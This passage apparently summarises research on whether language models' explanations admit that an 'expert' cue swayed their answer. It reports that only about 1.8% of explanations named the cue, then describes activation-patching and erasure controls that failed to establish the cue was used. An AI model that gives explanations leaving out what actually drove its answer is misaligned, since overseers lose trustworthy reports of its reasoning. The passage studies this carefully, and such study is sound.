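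An explanation that doesn't mention the cue isn't always wrong. If 22% of answers would have matched the wrong option anyway and about 90% did so with the cue, then roughly a quarter of the matching answers would have been the same without it. The reference value for a single answer therefore has to come from the paired run without the cue. The explanations were also cut off after 48 tokens (short pieces of text), and a few ended just before they would have mentioned the expert. Neither point comes close to explaining the 1.8% figure.

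An outsider could have explained the answer much better than the model did, because the expert's claim was in the transcript and anyone who knew how easily models follow such claims would have suspected it. So a correct explanation from the model would not have been evidence of introspection, but the model still failed to report a cause it could easily have named.

When an explanation omits a cue that changed the answer, the system may have represented the cue as a reason and left it out. But a cue can also change an answer without being represented as a reason, for instance by making one letter more likely. The process that writes the explanation might also use the cue without naming it, or ignore it and generate a plausible story. The text is the same in each case, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for signs that the explanation depended on which option the cue had named.

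Each sign looked promising until he added the right control. Copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage changed the model's next-word predictions by 0.194 on his scale. Copying them from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed the predictions by 0.189, so most of the effect came from copying anything at all. In Llama-3.2-3B, a pattern in the activations explained 95% of the variation in the cue, but erasing it shifted the predictions only 0.28% as much as changing the cue did. This shift was larger than the one from erasing a random pattern of similar shape, which many researchers would have accepted as proof. But erasing a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61 to 76% of the effect.

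These controls support the view that a system can contain information without using it for the task in question, a rule that applies well beyond explanations. Eftekharizadeh required the scrambled pattern to reproduce reliably less than half the effect, and set this threshold before examining the test data. One model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard on one of two kinds of edit. But he also reports that the edits aimed at the cue were about three and twelve times as large as the two control edits, which could explain the difference. Changing the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion, and the design can't separate these effects.

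When a control fails, he concludes only that use of the cue is "not established" for the pathway he tested, since the explanation might draw on the cue by another route or in a form his edits don't disturb. An experimenter can therefore mark the explanation as incomplete from the paired runs alone. To call it dishonest, she would also need to show that the model had access to the cause when it wrote the explanation, and these experiments don't determine whether it did.
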